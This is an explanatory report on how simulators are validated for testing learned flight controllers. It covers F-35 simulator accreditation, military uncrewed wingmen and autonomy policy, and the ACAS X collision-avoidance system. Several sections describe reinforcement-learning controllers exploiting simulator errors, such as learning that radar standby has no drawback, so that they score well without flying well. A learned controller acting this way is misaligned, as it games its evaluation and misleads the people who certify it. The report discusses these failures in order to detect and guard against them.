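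The simulation manual ties accreditation to a region of the operating envelope. Officials must set the acceptable uncertainty before they know how well the simulator performs, and may not accredit it until validation is complete for the intended region. Where no live data exist, they must discuss the results in light of that limitation and may have to refuse accreditation.

The manual does not repeat Gilmore's phrase, and it is somewhat more flexible than his memorandum because it allows extrapolation from physical law. It also lets testers validate a simulator's parts separately when they cannot test the whole. This is a sensible concession for an aircraft like the F-35, which nobody can test live against a full air-defence network. But valid parts do not guarantee a valid whole, and the JSE's faults in the interactions between models are a reason for caution. The manual therefore also asks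 testers to validate the connections between parts.

Testers must also justify the number of live trials in advance, usually with a power analysis. This calculates how likely a test is to detect an error of a given size. Suppose that, after very many runs, a simulator shows aircraft surviving 90% of missions, when the true figure is 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional 5% significance test, the testers would need about

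n = (1.96√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84√(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

live missions. With 20, the number of valid range missions of the F-35's combined attack type, they would miss it more often than not. A simulator can therefore pass a comparison with live data because it is accurate or because the comparison was too small to expose it. Under the manual, the report has to state the remaining uncertainty, which at least lets a reader tell these apart.

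### What a change in the software costs

The JSE represented the version of the F-35's software from the start of formal testing in 2018. DOT&E accepted this for the 2023 trials because later versions had added little. But the JSE was not available when testers evaluated two later series of software between April 2021 and June 2022. In February 2024 it was still neither configured nor accredited for the upgrades.

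Updates often caused problems in functions that had worked before, so testers could not simply reuse old results. One release needed twelve test versions instead of the expected four. Another added automatic ground-collision avoidance to two of the three F-35 variants but got no formal operational test, because it brought no new combat capability. That is a defensible way to limit testing, but a safety certifier would want to examine the addition of a system that can take control from the pilot.

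The programme had planned a new software version every six months but later settled for one every twelve. A learned controller can change far more often. The X-62A's engineers, for example, loaded new versions just before take-off. The department's manual requires AI-enabled systems to have a plan that identifies the retesting needed as models are retrained, a monitoring plan to spot changes that call for more tests, and support for returning to an earlier version if a fielded one misbehaves. It sets no minimum amount of retesting. Test plans for weapons that select their own targets must also satisfy the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

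One of the manual's best ideas is an independent test set that testers keep from the developers and that includes conditions unlike those in training. This works well for an image classifier because testers can collect photographs it has never seen. In reinforcement learning, which the manual excludes, the controller generates its own training data by acting in a simulator. Testers could withhold some scenarios, but if they run them in the same simulator, the tests will contain the same simulator errors as the training.

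### How training finds a simulator's errors

A pilot flies the JSE much as he or she would fly a real F-35, so an error in simulating a manoeuvre that no pilot would attempt does no harm. But reinforcement learning can exploit such an error, much as the search that designed the carrier brakes exploited an arithmetic overflow.

A learned controller could easily exploit the missile-warning program from the range missions. Switching a real radar to standby makes an aircraft harder to find but also deprives the pilot of information. In that program, radar tracks of incoming missiles continued even in standby. A human pilot knows that a radar in standby detects nothing, and so has little reason to test whether the software behaves the same way. A controller trained there could learn that standby has no drawback and win simulated fights with tactics that would fail in real ones.

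This tendency does not require a spectacular bug. A controller's score in the simulator can be written as

simulated score = true score + simulator's error,

where the error is positive if the simulator flatters that controller. A search for the highest simulated score favours controllers that are good and also controllers that the simulator flatters. Suppose that true scores vary between candidates with a standard deviation of σ, that errors vary independently with a standard deviation of τ, and that both follow bell curves centred on their averages, with an average error of zero. If the best of N candidates is expected to be m standard deviations above average, the simulator overstates the winner's score by

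m × τ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With σ = 10 and τ = 5, the best of 1,000 candidates (m ≈ 3.24) appears to be 36 points above average but is really 29 above. The best of a million (m ≈ 4.86) appears to be 54 points above average but is really 43 above. The longer search finds a better controller, but the overstatement grows from 7 points to 11.

The proportion of the winner's apparent lead that comes from simulator error matters more for certification. It equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), which is a fifth in this example. If training has already made all the candidates about equally good, so that σ falls to 1, the proportion rises to 96%, and the developers are then mostly selecting for the simulator's mistakes. These numbers are only illustrative, because real training adjusts one network step by step instead of choosing among independent candidates, but it also pushes the network towards errors that make it look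 better than it is.

Human crews can also learn a simulator's quirks, and most of the JSE pilots had practised in it. Heron's AlphaDogfight agent differed partly in how much it practised, training through billions of fights. Pilots also bring habits from real aircraft and may recognise and report an implausible trick, while the agent had only its score to guide it.

### Validating a simulator for a learned controller

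A simulator's valid domain is usually described by mission conditions, such as altitude, weather and type of enemy. This is nearly enough for human pilots, because their training keeps them within a familiar range of manoeuvres. But a learned controller can stay within all the listed conditions and still put the aircraft into a state for which no live data exist.

Testers could deal with this by recording the states that the trained controller visits and comparing them with the states covered by live flights. For any state that live flights did not cover, they would have to gather more live data, rely on well-established physics or use a run-time monitor to keep the aircraft out of that state. They would have to repeat the comparison after retraining, since the new version may visit different states. The simulator's accreditation would then depend partly on the controller, even if the simulator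 had not changed. The existing manual partly supports this, because it requires officials to review a previously validated simulator before a new use.

Another safeguard is to train the controller in one simulator and score it in another built by a separate team. The AI manual recommends a related technique, differential testing, which compares similar programs and treats differences in their results as a sign of a fault. If a controller wins 95% of its fights in the first simulator and 60% in the second, it has probably exploited something in the first. This can reveal an exploit without a flight test, but only if the simulators do not share the faulty model. If both use the same missile software, an error in that software would affect both scores.

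The simulator used to score a controller also has to stay out of its development. DOT&E's 2020 report recommends using the JSE for advanced training, developing tactics and testing future versions of the F-35. This makes good use of an expensive facility when the pilots are human. But if developers of a learned controller repeatedly tried versions in the JSE and kept the best, they would begin to select versions that benefit from the JSE's errors, even if they did no training there.

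Real flights are still necessary. Paired flights can correct a simulator's average error, as with the small drones, but a correction measured on one controller may not fit its successor, because further training may have led the successor to exploit a different simulator error.

### The 2025 cuts at the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned the smaller office might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

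A smaller DOT&E would probably not have made the JSE available much sooner. The documented causes of the simulator's delay were integration faults, contracts, licences and the pandemic, and the public reports do not blame DOT&E's reviews. There is still some case for the order. DOT&E does not run most tests itself, and under the simulation manual the test organisations, not DOT&E, accredit simulators. A second review also takes time, and the F-35's testing was slow.

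DOT&E checks the work of organisations that have an interest in finishing. Under the manual, it reviews validation plans for the programmes it oversees, analyses the simulated results independently and approves any exceptions, including a waiver that lets scored runs go ahead before accreditation. For the F-35, DOT&E had to decide whether tests in a simulator with 65 open deficiencies would be adequate. A learned controller would add to this work, because someone would have to look for errors the controller exploits as well as ordinary ones, and repeat the search after retraining.

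The order did not cancel either manual, and the department still publishes both in their December 2024 versions. DOT&E, which issued the AI manual, would have to prepare its promised update on reinforcement learning with about half the staff.

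## Beyond-visual-range combat and uncrewed wingmen

In combat beyond visual range, crews fire missiles at targets they can detect only with radar and other sensors. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights as routine and this longer-range combat as the next step. DARPA expects its research to help the uncrewed wingmen that the US Air Force ordered into production in June 2026. These aircraft carry no safety pilot, so more of the case for their safety has to come from simulators, monitors and earlier flights.

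### Why long-range combat is harder to simulate

The outcome of a gun fight depends mainly on how two aircraft turn, climb and lose speed, which engineers can check against flight data. At long range, an aircraft has to detect the enemy, identify it, track it through jamming, launch a missile within range and hit a target that is trying to escape. Each of these five steps needs its own model, and errors in the models compound. Running more simulated fights would not reduce the resulting error. If a simulator gives each step an 80% chance of success, the simulated attack succeeds 33% of the time. The real attack would succeed only 17% of the time if the true figure for each step were 70%, and 59% of the time if it were 90%.

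Jamming is especially sensitive to such errors. A radar signal spreads out on its way to the target and again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance R. A jammer on the target sends its signal only one way, so that signal weakens with the square of the distance. The ratio of echo to jamming is therefore proportional to

Pσ / (JR²),

where P is the radar's power, σ measures how strongly the target reflects and J is the jammer's power. The radar sees through the jamming once this ratio is high enough, at a range proportional to √(Pσ/J). If the enemy's jammer is four times as powerful as the simulator assumes, that range halves. Without jamming, the target would have to reflect sixteen times less than expected to have the same effect.

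Engineers can measure P on their own radar, but they depend largely on intelligence for an enemy's jammers and missiles. The enemy can also change a jammer's software after the tests. The F-35's testers had the same difficulty with enemy air defences.

An opponent also has more freedom at long range. In a gun fight, physics tightly limits what an opponent can do in the next second, but a distant one can leave its radar off, pretend to retreat or fire early to force the other side to turn away. Self-play can discover such tactics, but only those that work in the simulator. If the simulated missile flies farther than the real one, both sides will learn tactics suited to the wrong range.

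It may be easier to show that an agent flies safely in long-range combat than in a dogfight, because aircraft dozens of miles apart are unlikely to collide and spend much of their time in ordinary turns and climbs that simulators model well. It is harder to show that the agent will win and that it will fire only at the right aircraft.

### DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme

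DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) develops software for several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the software will fly first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft. HSToday lists two areas of work, the agents' tactics and fast, accurate simulation models that "capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data".

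Design Development Today reports that BAE Systems received $4 million to build machine-learned models of sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. *Lockheed Lands $4.6M AI DARPA Contract* describes similar work on surrogate models, fast approximations of more detailed simulations. Speed matters because reinforcement learning can need billions of simulated fights. Shephard Media reports that the programme is also meant to bring the government's existing models closer to how its systems perform in the real world.

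An ordinary missile model might return a 60% chance of a hit. A model that captures uncertainty might add that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80%. One common way to get such a range is to train several networks on the same problem and compare their predictions:

total variance = average variance within the networks + variance between their average predictions.

The first term represents chance, such as whether a particular missile's fuse works, and the second represents ignorance, which shrinks as data accumulate. If five networks predict hit rates between 58% and 62% at one altitude and between 20% and 90% at another, testers need more flights at the second altitude.

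Such models could also make it harder for training to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Designers could score an agent by its average result minus a penalty for uncertainty, so a tactic that works only where the networks disagree would get a low score.

The weakness is that networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. If nobody has recorded a certain jamming technique, none will represent it, and the stated range may be far too narrow. Flights can improve the models of the F-16's own radar and handling, but friendly aircraft can only imitate an enemy's equipment.

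Automatic improvement also complicates accreditation. Testers would have to keep some flights out of the training data to satisfy the Pentagon's simulation manual, and an updated model might give different results from the one officials approved. Testers could usefully count how often live results fall within the model's 90% ranges. DARPA does not appear to have published such a comparison.

### The VENOM F-16s

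AIR's first aircraft come from the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model programme (VENOM), which converts ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for AI agents. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes months of ground tests and simulation dating back to 2024. Pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and an agent took control in flight in July.

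A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA says the kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. That should make results from VENOM easier to apply to other F-16s than results from the X-62A, a unique research aircraft. A group of aircraft can also test agents that have to cooperate.

The pilot's switch protects against bad flying more than bad tactics. A pilot can feel an aircraft rolling the wrong way, but in a long-range fight an agent's mistake may be turning on its radar too early, and the consequences could take minutes to appear. A test would reveal them only if the simulated enemy reacted as a real one would.

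The published record is limited. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis : un F-16 de combat piloté par l'intelligence artificielle réussit son vol* (2026) notes that officials have not disclosed how long the agent had control or which manoeuvres it flew. James Valpiani, who managed the programme for DARPA until July, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

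### Which software has flown the uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, carrying extra sensors and weapons and taking risks that pilots would otherwise face. General Atomics first flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025. Anduril started ground tests of its YFQ-44A in April 2025 and flew it that October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. The announcements of these tests include no simulator results.

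An autopilot keeps such an aircraft under control, while mission-autonomy software handles the wider task. Oxford (2026) reports in *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* that Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software generated the YFQ-42A's piloting commands during a four-hour flight. One person on the ground supervised the aircraft as it worked with crewed fighters. By February 2026 the Air Force had put autonomy software on both prototypes through a common, government-owned architecture, which is meant to let the service move software between aircraft.

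Oxford's account does not state whether Sidekick is learned, hand-written or a mixture. Shield AI, another supplier in the programme, trained agents for the X-62A, but its wingman software may not work the same way. Without this information, the flights cannot count as evidence about learned controllers.

### The April 2026 crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. The aircraft was lost, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The company changed the software and resumed flying after safety reviews. The fault was in a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Neither account suggests that the autopilot was learned.

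Weight and balance matter most near the ground. An aircraft's takeoff speed rises with the square root of its weight, so an aircraft 10% heavier than the weight its autopilot uses needs about 5% more speed. If its centre of gravity is too far back, the aircraft is less stable and its nose responds more sharply to the controls. General Atomics has not disclosed the size or direction of the error.

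The crash is still relevant to learned controllers, because they would all rely on an autopilot or similar software to carry out their commands. A simulator can easily miss this kind of fault. If it takes the aircraft's weight from the same incorrect calculation as the autopilot, every simulated take-off will succeed. A run-time monitor that used the same figure would also mispredict the aircraft's path, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

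Ryan does not give the number of flights before the crash. With one failure in n independent flights, the 95% upper bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

With one crash in 100 flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 4.7%, compared with 3.0% for 100 flights without a failure. A developer who excludes the crash from the data because the software has since changed must also exclude the flights without a failure on the old software.

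### Production before the choice of software

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, four months ahead of schedule. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that it also chose six companies to compete for the mission software that will direct them. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI will take part in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to name one main software supplier by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the aircraft.

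That order is workable if engineers can establish the safety of the airframe and autopilot separately from that of the mission software. But six months is a short time to test the mission software. A supplier that flew twice a week without a failure would complete 52 flights. That would give an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate per flight, and the bound would hold only if the supplier never changed its software in that time.

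The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides "a combat capability aligned with warfighter needs and feedback". This is a sensible way to avoid paying for software nobody wants to use, but the condition as announced is based on performance and user opinion, with no stated limit on unsafe behaviour.

The Air Force said in June that it could buy more than 150 uncrewed wingmen by the end of the decade. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a larger target in September. By that month Anduril's YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but the company was still working towards a true demonstration of teaming with crewed aircraft, according to *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* reports that the Air Force was also preparing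 to test its wingmen in an exercise called Emerald Flag.

The Air Force does not appear to have published how it judged the prototypes airworthy with no safety pilot on board. Both first flew before the new edition of the airworthiness handbook came out in May 2026. Officials can approve a test flight partly because it keeps the aircraft away from people, which limits the harm from a crash but does not show that a crash is unlikely. That reason does not apply when the aircraft flies beside a crewed F-35. The Air Force also does not appear to have released failure rates or said whether a run-time monitor can overrule the mission software. It declined to disclose the contracts' value or the number of each aircraft it had ordered.

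### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on armed autonomous systems is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It classifies systems by who selects the target, regardless of how the software flies the aircraft.

| | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects targets | An operator | The weapon, once somebody activates it |
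| Realistic testing | Required | Required |
| Senior review | Not required | Required before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions |

An operator can select a specific target group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but naming a general type of aircraft does not count as selecting a target group. A wingman with an entirely learned controller would therefore be semi-autonomous if a pilot told it which enemy flight to attack, but autonomous if told to attack any fighter of a certain model. The Air Force describes its wingmen as semi-autonomous. If it is using the directive's definition, they need no senior review.

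The directive requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. After initial operational testing, they must check that further changes have not degraded critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. These are the right requirements for long-range combat, but the directive requires "sufficient confidence" without specifying a failure rate or a number of tests. It also does not specify how to validate a simulated adversary when testers have no live data on the real one.

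Each senior review involves two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or environment change enough to take it outside the earlier approval. It is a matter of judgement whether retraining a network is such a change. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the directive does not define the appropriate level or specify who decides it.

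The latest update was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest publicly available.

The categories may soon matter more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But a software update could turn a semi-autonomous wingman into an autonomous one without visibly changing the aircraft, and the 2023 text would normally require senior review of that change.

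### Fielding early or testing more first

The best argument for fielding wingmen early is that some of the missing evidence can come only from use. Squadrons would learn how the aircraft behave in bad weather, with worn parts and among busy pilots, and engineers could use those findings to correct the simulators. A long test programme may also prepare an aircraft for an enemy that has since changed its equipment. Hegseth draws a similar lesson from Ukraine in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, calling for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The April crash also showed that an uncrewed aircraft can fail without killing a pilot.

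CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in combat. But it proposes a fairly cautious approach of experimenting in exercises that the United States controls, with systematic analysis after each mission. Hegseth goes further in a September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems. He tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay and allows interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not cover wingmen, and its reasoning is harder to apply to them because their long-range tests depend heavily on unvalidated models of the enemy.

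Those who want fuller testing first can reply that peacetime use will not supply the data long-range simulators most need. Squadrons will learn about take-offs and formation flying, but probably not about the jamming an enemy is saving for a war. Copies of the same software can also fail together. Suppose a new jamming technique has a 5% chance of defeating any given wingman in a force of 100. If failures are independent, about five wingmen will be lost. If the weakness is in software they all share, there is a 95% chance of losing none and a 5% chance of losing all 100. Using several suppliers would reduce this danger, but the Air Force plans to choose one main supplier for its first wingmen.

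Learning from use also requires somebody to collect and study the results. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey, published in October 2026, of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their plans may improve. But fielding a system early and not monitoring it would mean accepting the risk without gaining the knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

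The case for early use is strongest for unarmed flights in exercises, where failures are visible and engineers can correct them before the next flight. It is much weaker for letting a wingman choose targets at long range, where a mistake could kill people on a friendly or civilian aircraft. Success in exercises would also be weak evidence of how the software would respond to an enemy's deception.

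## The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

Civil aviation has approved one system that comes close to being a learned controller, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). It warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its engineers described statistically how aircraft fly, assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, and had a computer calculate the best advice for each situation, rather than writing the advice as rules.

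The calculation involved no trial and error, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page by a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes it as machine learning. In the airline version, a pilot carries out the advice. ACAS X therefore closely resembles a learned controller but is not strictly one. The evidence for it is far more complete than anything published about the military agents.

### From written rules to a calculated table

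Large airliners already carried an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close to each other, it picks the gentlest climb or descent that would separate them, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds.

Hand-written rules can be hard to inspect in practice. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that even a small change to TCAS can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. The rules also work badly when people behave unexpectedly. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other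 crew, and the aircraft collided.

The designers of ACAS X treated the problem as a Markov decision process, the framework of states, actions, chance and rewards that reinforcement learning also uses. In the airline version, ACAS Xa, the state consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible instructions to the pilot, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 of them. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that pilots take varying times to respond. It penalizes near collisions heavily, and also applies a small penalty for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert.

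In reinforcement learning, an agent discovers the consequences of its actions by trying them. Here the designers had already written down the probabilities, so a computer could calculate the best action by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards one step at a time. The expected cost of action a in state s is

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

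where c is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action there, which the computer has already worked out.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. One step before a possible collision, the risk of a near collision is 0.05% if the system stays silent and 0.01% if it tells the pilot to climb. The average penalty is then 5 for silence and 1 + 1 = 2 for the alert, so the system alerts. If the two risks were 0.006% and 0.001%, the average penalties would be 0.6 and 1.1, so the system would stay silent. The ratio of the near-collision penalty to the alert penalty determines how much risk justifies interrupting a pilot.

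Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that the problem may need as many as 10 million states. An ordinary computer took about ten minutes to calculate the table, which filled 300 megabytes. The calculation includes every trajectory the model allows, weighted by its probability, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the trajectories it samples.

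Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when the other aircraft is at nearly the same height and still some way off, the calculated policy is to wait, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up above the other. The engineers could trace this delay to the penalties and probabilities they had chosen, whereas the interceptor drone's designers never explained its rudder movements.

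### What engineers can check in the table

The finished table does not change in flight. Once a second, ACAS X estimates the probabilities of the states the aircraft might be in, uses them to average each action's costs in the table, and picks the action with the lowest average. Engineers can plot any slice of the table to see where the advice changes, and a program can check every entry. To update the logic, engineers calculate a new table and load it onto the aircraft without changing the code.

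Checking every entry in the table does not quite cover every situation, because real altitudes and speeds fall between its grid points and the software has to interpolate. The software also adds some penalties during flight, such as one for telling a low-flying aircraft to descend. A larger problem is that checking the table cannot show whether the assumptions behind it are true. If real pilots respond more slowly than the modelled ones, the table can be optimal for the model and still give poor advice.

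### Encounter models built from radar records

Near collisions are so rare that simulating ordinary traffic would waste almost all the computing time. The developers therefore use an encounter model, a statistical model that generates only situations in which two aircraft come close. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace such models to the mid-1980s. The early models used at most a few thousand recorded encounters, and a later data set had more than 427,000.

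Researchers built the current US encounter models from nine months of radar tracks. They picked out the encounters and fitted two linked probability models, one that generates a starting situation and one that generates how the aircraft change speed and direction from moment to moment. Both preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. A simulator then runs each encounter with and without a collision-avoidance system.

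In its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, evaluated a revised version of ACAS Xa for the European regulator. It started from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data and generated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or roughly 400 years of the world's jet traffic at today's level.

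Each recorded hour was therefore the basis for about 2,500 simulated hours. A simulation this large has little sampling error, but it may omit kinds of encounter that are missing from the radar data. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service for this reason. Two other organisations also used their own simulators to analyse samples of its encounters. None of the published military tests seems to have had this safeguard.

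### The risk ratio

The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

Suppose that 20,000 of a million simulated encounters would end in a near mid-air collision if no aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The risk ratios below come from Kochenderfer and colleagues' 2012 simulations.

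| System | Near mid-air collisions | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 1 |
| TCAS | 1,792 | 0.0896 |
| ACAS X | 960 | 0.0480 |

ACAS X removes 46% of the risk that remains with TCAS, since 960/1,792 is 0.54. But the ratio does not show what caused the remaining 960 cases. They could all be dangerous encounters that the system failed to resolve. Or 900 could be unresolved and 60 could be encounters that would have ended safely without an alert. Passengers in those 60 aircraft pairs would be worse off because of ACAS X, although the risk ratio would be the same.

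The result also depends on which encounters are used. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a 2018 paper on finding failures in ACAS X, collects results for one version of ACAS Xa on three sets of encounters.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | Near mid-air collisions per million, TCAS | The same, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
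| SA01 | 0.1 million | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

If all encounters in the SAVAL set count equally, the set produced about 27,000 near mid-air collisions with ACAS Xa in use, enough to measure their rate to within about 1%. The difference between a 17% and a 54% reduction must therefore come mostly from the choice of encounters. Testers would learn more from using another encounter model than from drawing another 75 million encounters from the same one.

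EUROCONTROL found that the revised ACAS Xa was 16 to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed its advice, and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer alerts. TCAS was better in some cases, such as encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet in which both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xa issued advice in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL attributes this difference to aircraft that were converging very slowly and found that it did not reduce safety. It recommended accepting the system, which is reasonable given the overall gain, but an average improvement can include groups of flights for which the old system was safer.

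### Whether pilots would accept the alerts

A safe system is of little use if it alerts so often that pilots start to ignore it. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Pilots and controllers are the right people to decide whether such an alert is a nuisance, because it concerns their own work.

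During development, an expert team set targets, such as fewer alerts that reverse earlier advice. The engineers then adjusted the system and simulated it again, and had done so six times by 2012. Experts also reviewed individual encounters. In one, two aircraft were levelling off 500 feet apart, as their pilots intended. TCAS issued one crew an instruction to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then reversed it to a climb. ACAS X only advised the crew against descending, which they probably had no plan to do.

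The ACAS X programme used expert judgement to decide what counted as acceptable and measured collision risk separately. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) likewise treats safety, suitability and acceptability as separate aims of the tuning.

The 2012 simulations also showed that ACAS X handled side-by-side approaches to parallel runways worse than TCAS did, issuing 38% more alerts. Its designers had not included these approaches in the model used to optimise the system. The engineers found the problem because they tested on separate simulations of that procedure.

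The developers tuned every version on the same four sources of encounters, so the final version may suit those sources better than it suits real traffic. EUROCONTROL's later test on European radar data is a good check on this, though EUROCONTROL took the structure of its encounter model from the American one.

### Flight tests and the RTCA standard

Katz and colleagues describe two kinds of flight test. In the developmental tests, crews flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, always at safe separations. The team used the data to correct its simulators and found several performance problems. In the operational evaluation, airline pilots flew with the system across the United States for nine months. The evaluation led to changes in the aircraft-tracking software and in the traffic alerts, which draw pilots' attention to nearby aircraft before any advice to manoeuvre.

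There were too few flights to measure the collision risk. Even if all 279 encounters had been independent, random and free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 1%, or 10,000 per million, far above the simulated rate of 174 per million for the LLCEM encounters. The risk figures came from simulation, and the flights were useful for checking the models and the pilots' reactions.

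RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Its committee includes regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions for pilots and air traffic controllers, and outside groups often repeat the evaluations. The standard specifies the required performance and tests, and contains the logic itself as computer code. Manufacturers therefore implement the same logic, and the simulations apply to all of their products. The FAA then approves the equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft.

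Approval also covers how people respond to the system's advice. Pilots must put it ahead of an air traffic controller's instructions, and a controller who learns that an aircraft is following such advice must stop directing that aircraft. Aircraft also broadcast each manoeuvre the system advises, so that researchers and regulators can look for problems while the system is in use.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) identifies TCAS and ACAS Xa as the systems that satisfy European requirements, and notes that Europe had not approved the rest of the ACAS X family. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, American and European regulators had both permitted ACAS X by January 2026. The Air Current reports that the FAA had not committed to requiring aircraft to carry it.

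The collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 showed a limit that optimisation could not have removed. Both TCAS and ACAS Xa withhold advice to manoeuvre when an aircraft is close to the ground. An FAA official told investigators that either system would have given only a traffic alert. A prototype for helicopters, ACAS Xr, would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, objects that a proposed law would only require the FAA to study whether it is feasible to allow alerts at lower altitudes.

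### Searching for failures with reinforcement learning

Random simulation estimates how often a system fails, but it is slow to find the ways the system can fail. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a reinforcement-learning agent to search for failures by controlling the system's surroundings. For ACAS X, the agent chose how the pilots manoeuvred whenever they were not responding to advice, including during the few seconds between receiving advice and acting on it. The agent searched for the most probable sequence of events that ended in a near mid-air collision.

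The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the steps' log probabilities. The agent can therefore receive log p as its reward at each step, where p is the probability of the manoeuvre it chose. At the end, it gets a bonus if the aircraft nearly collide, or otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed each other. To maximise its total reward, the agent must first cause a failure and then find the most likely way to cause it.

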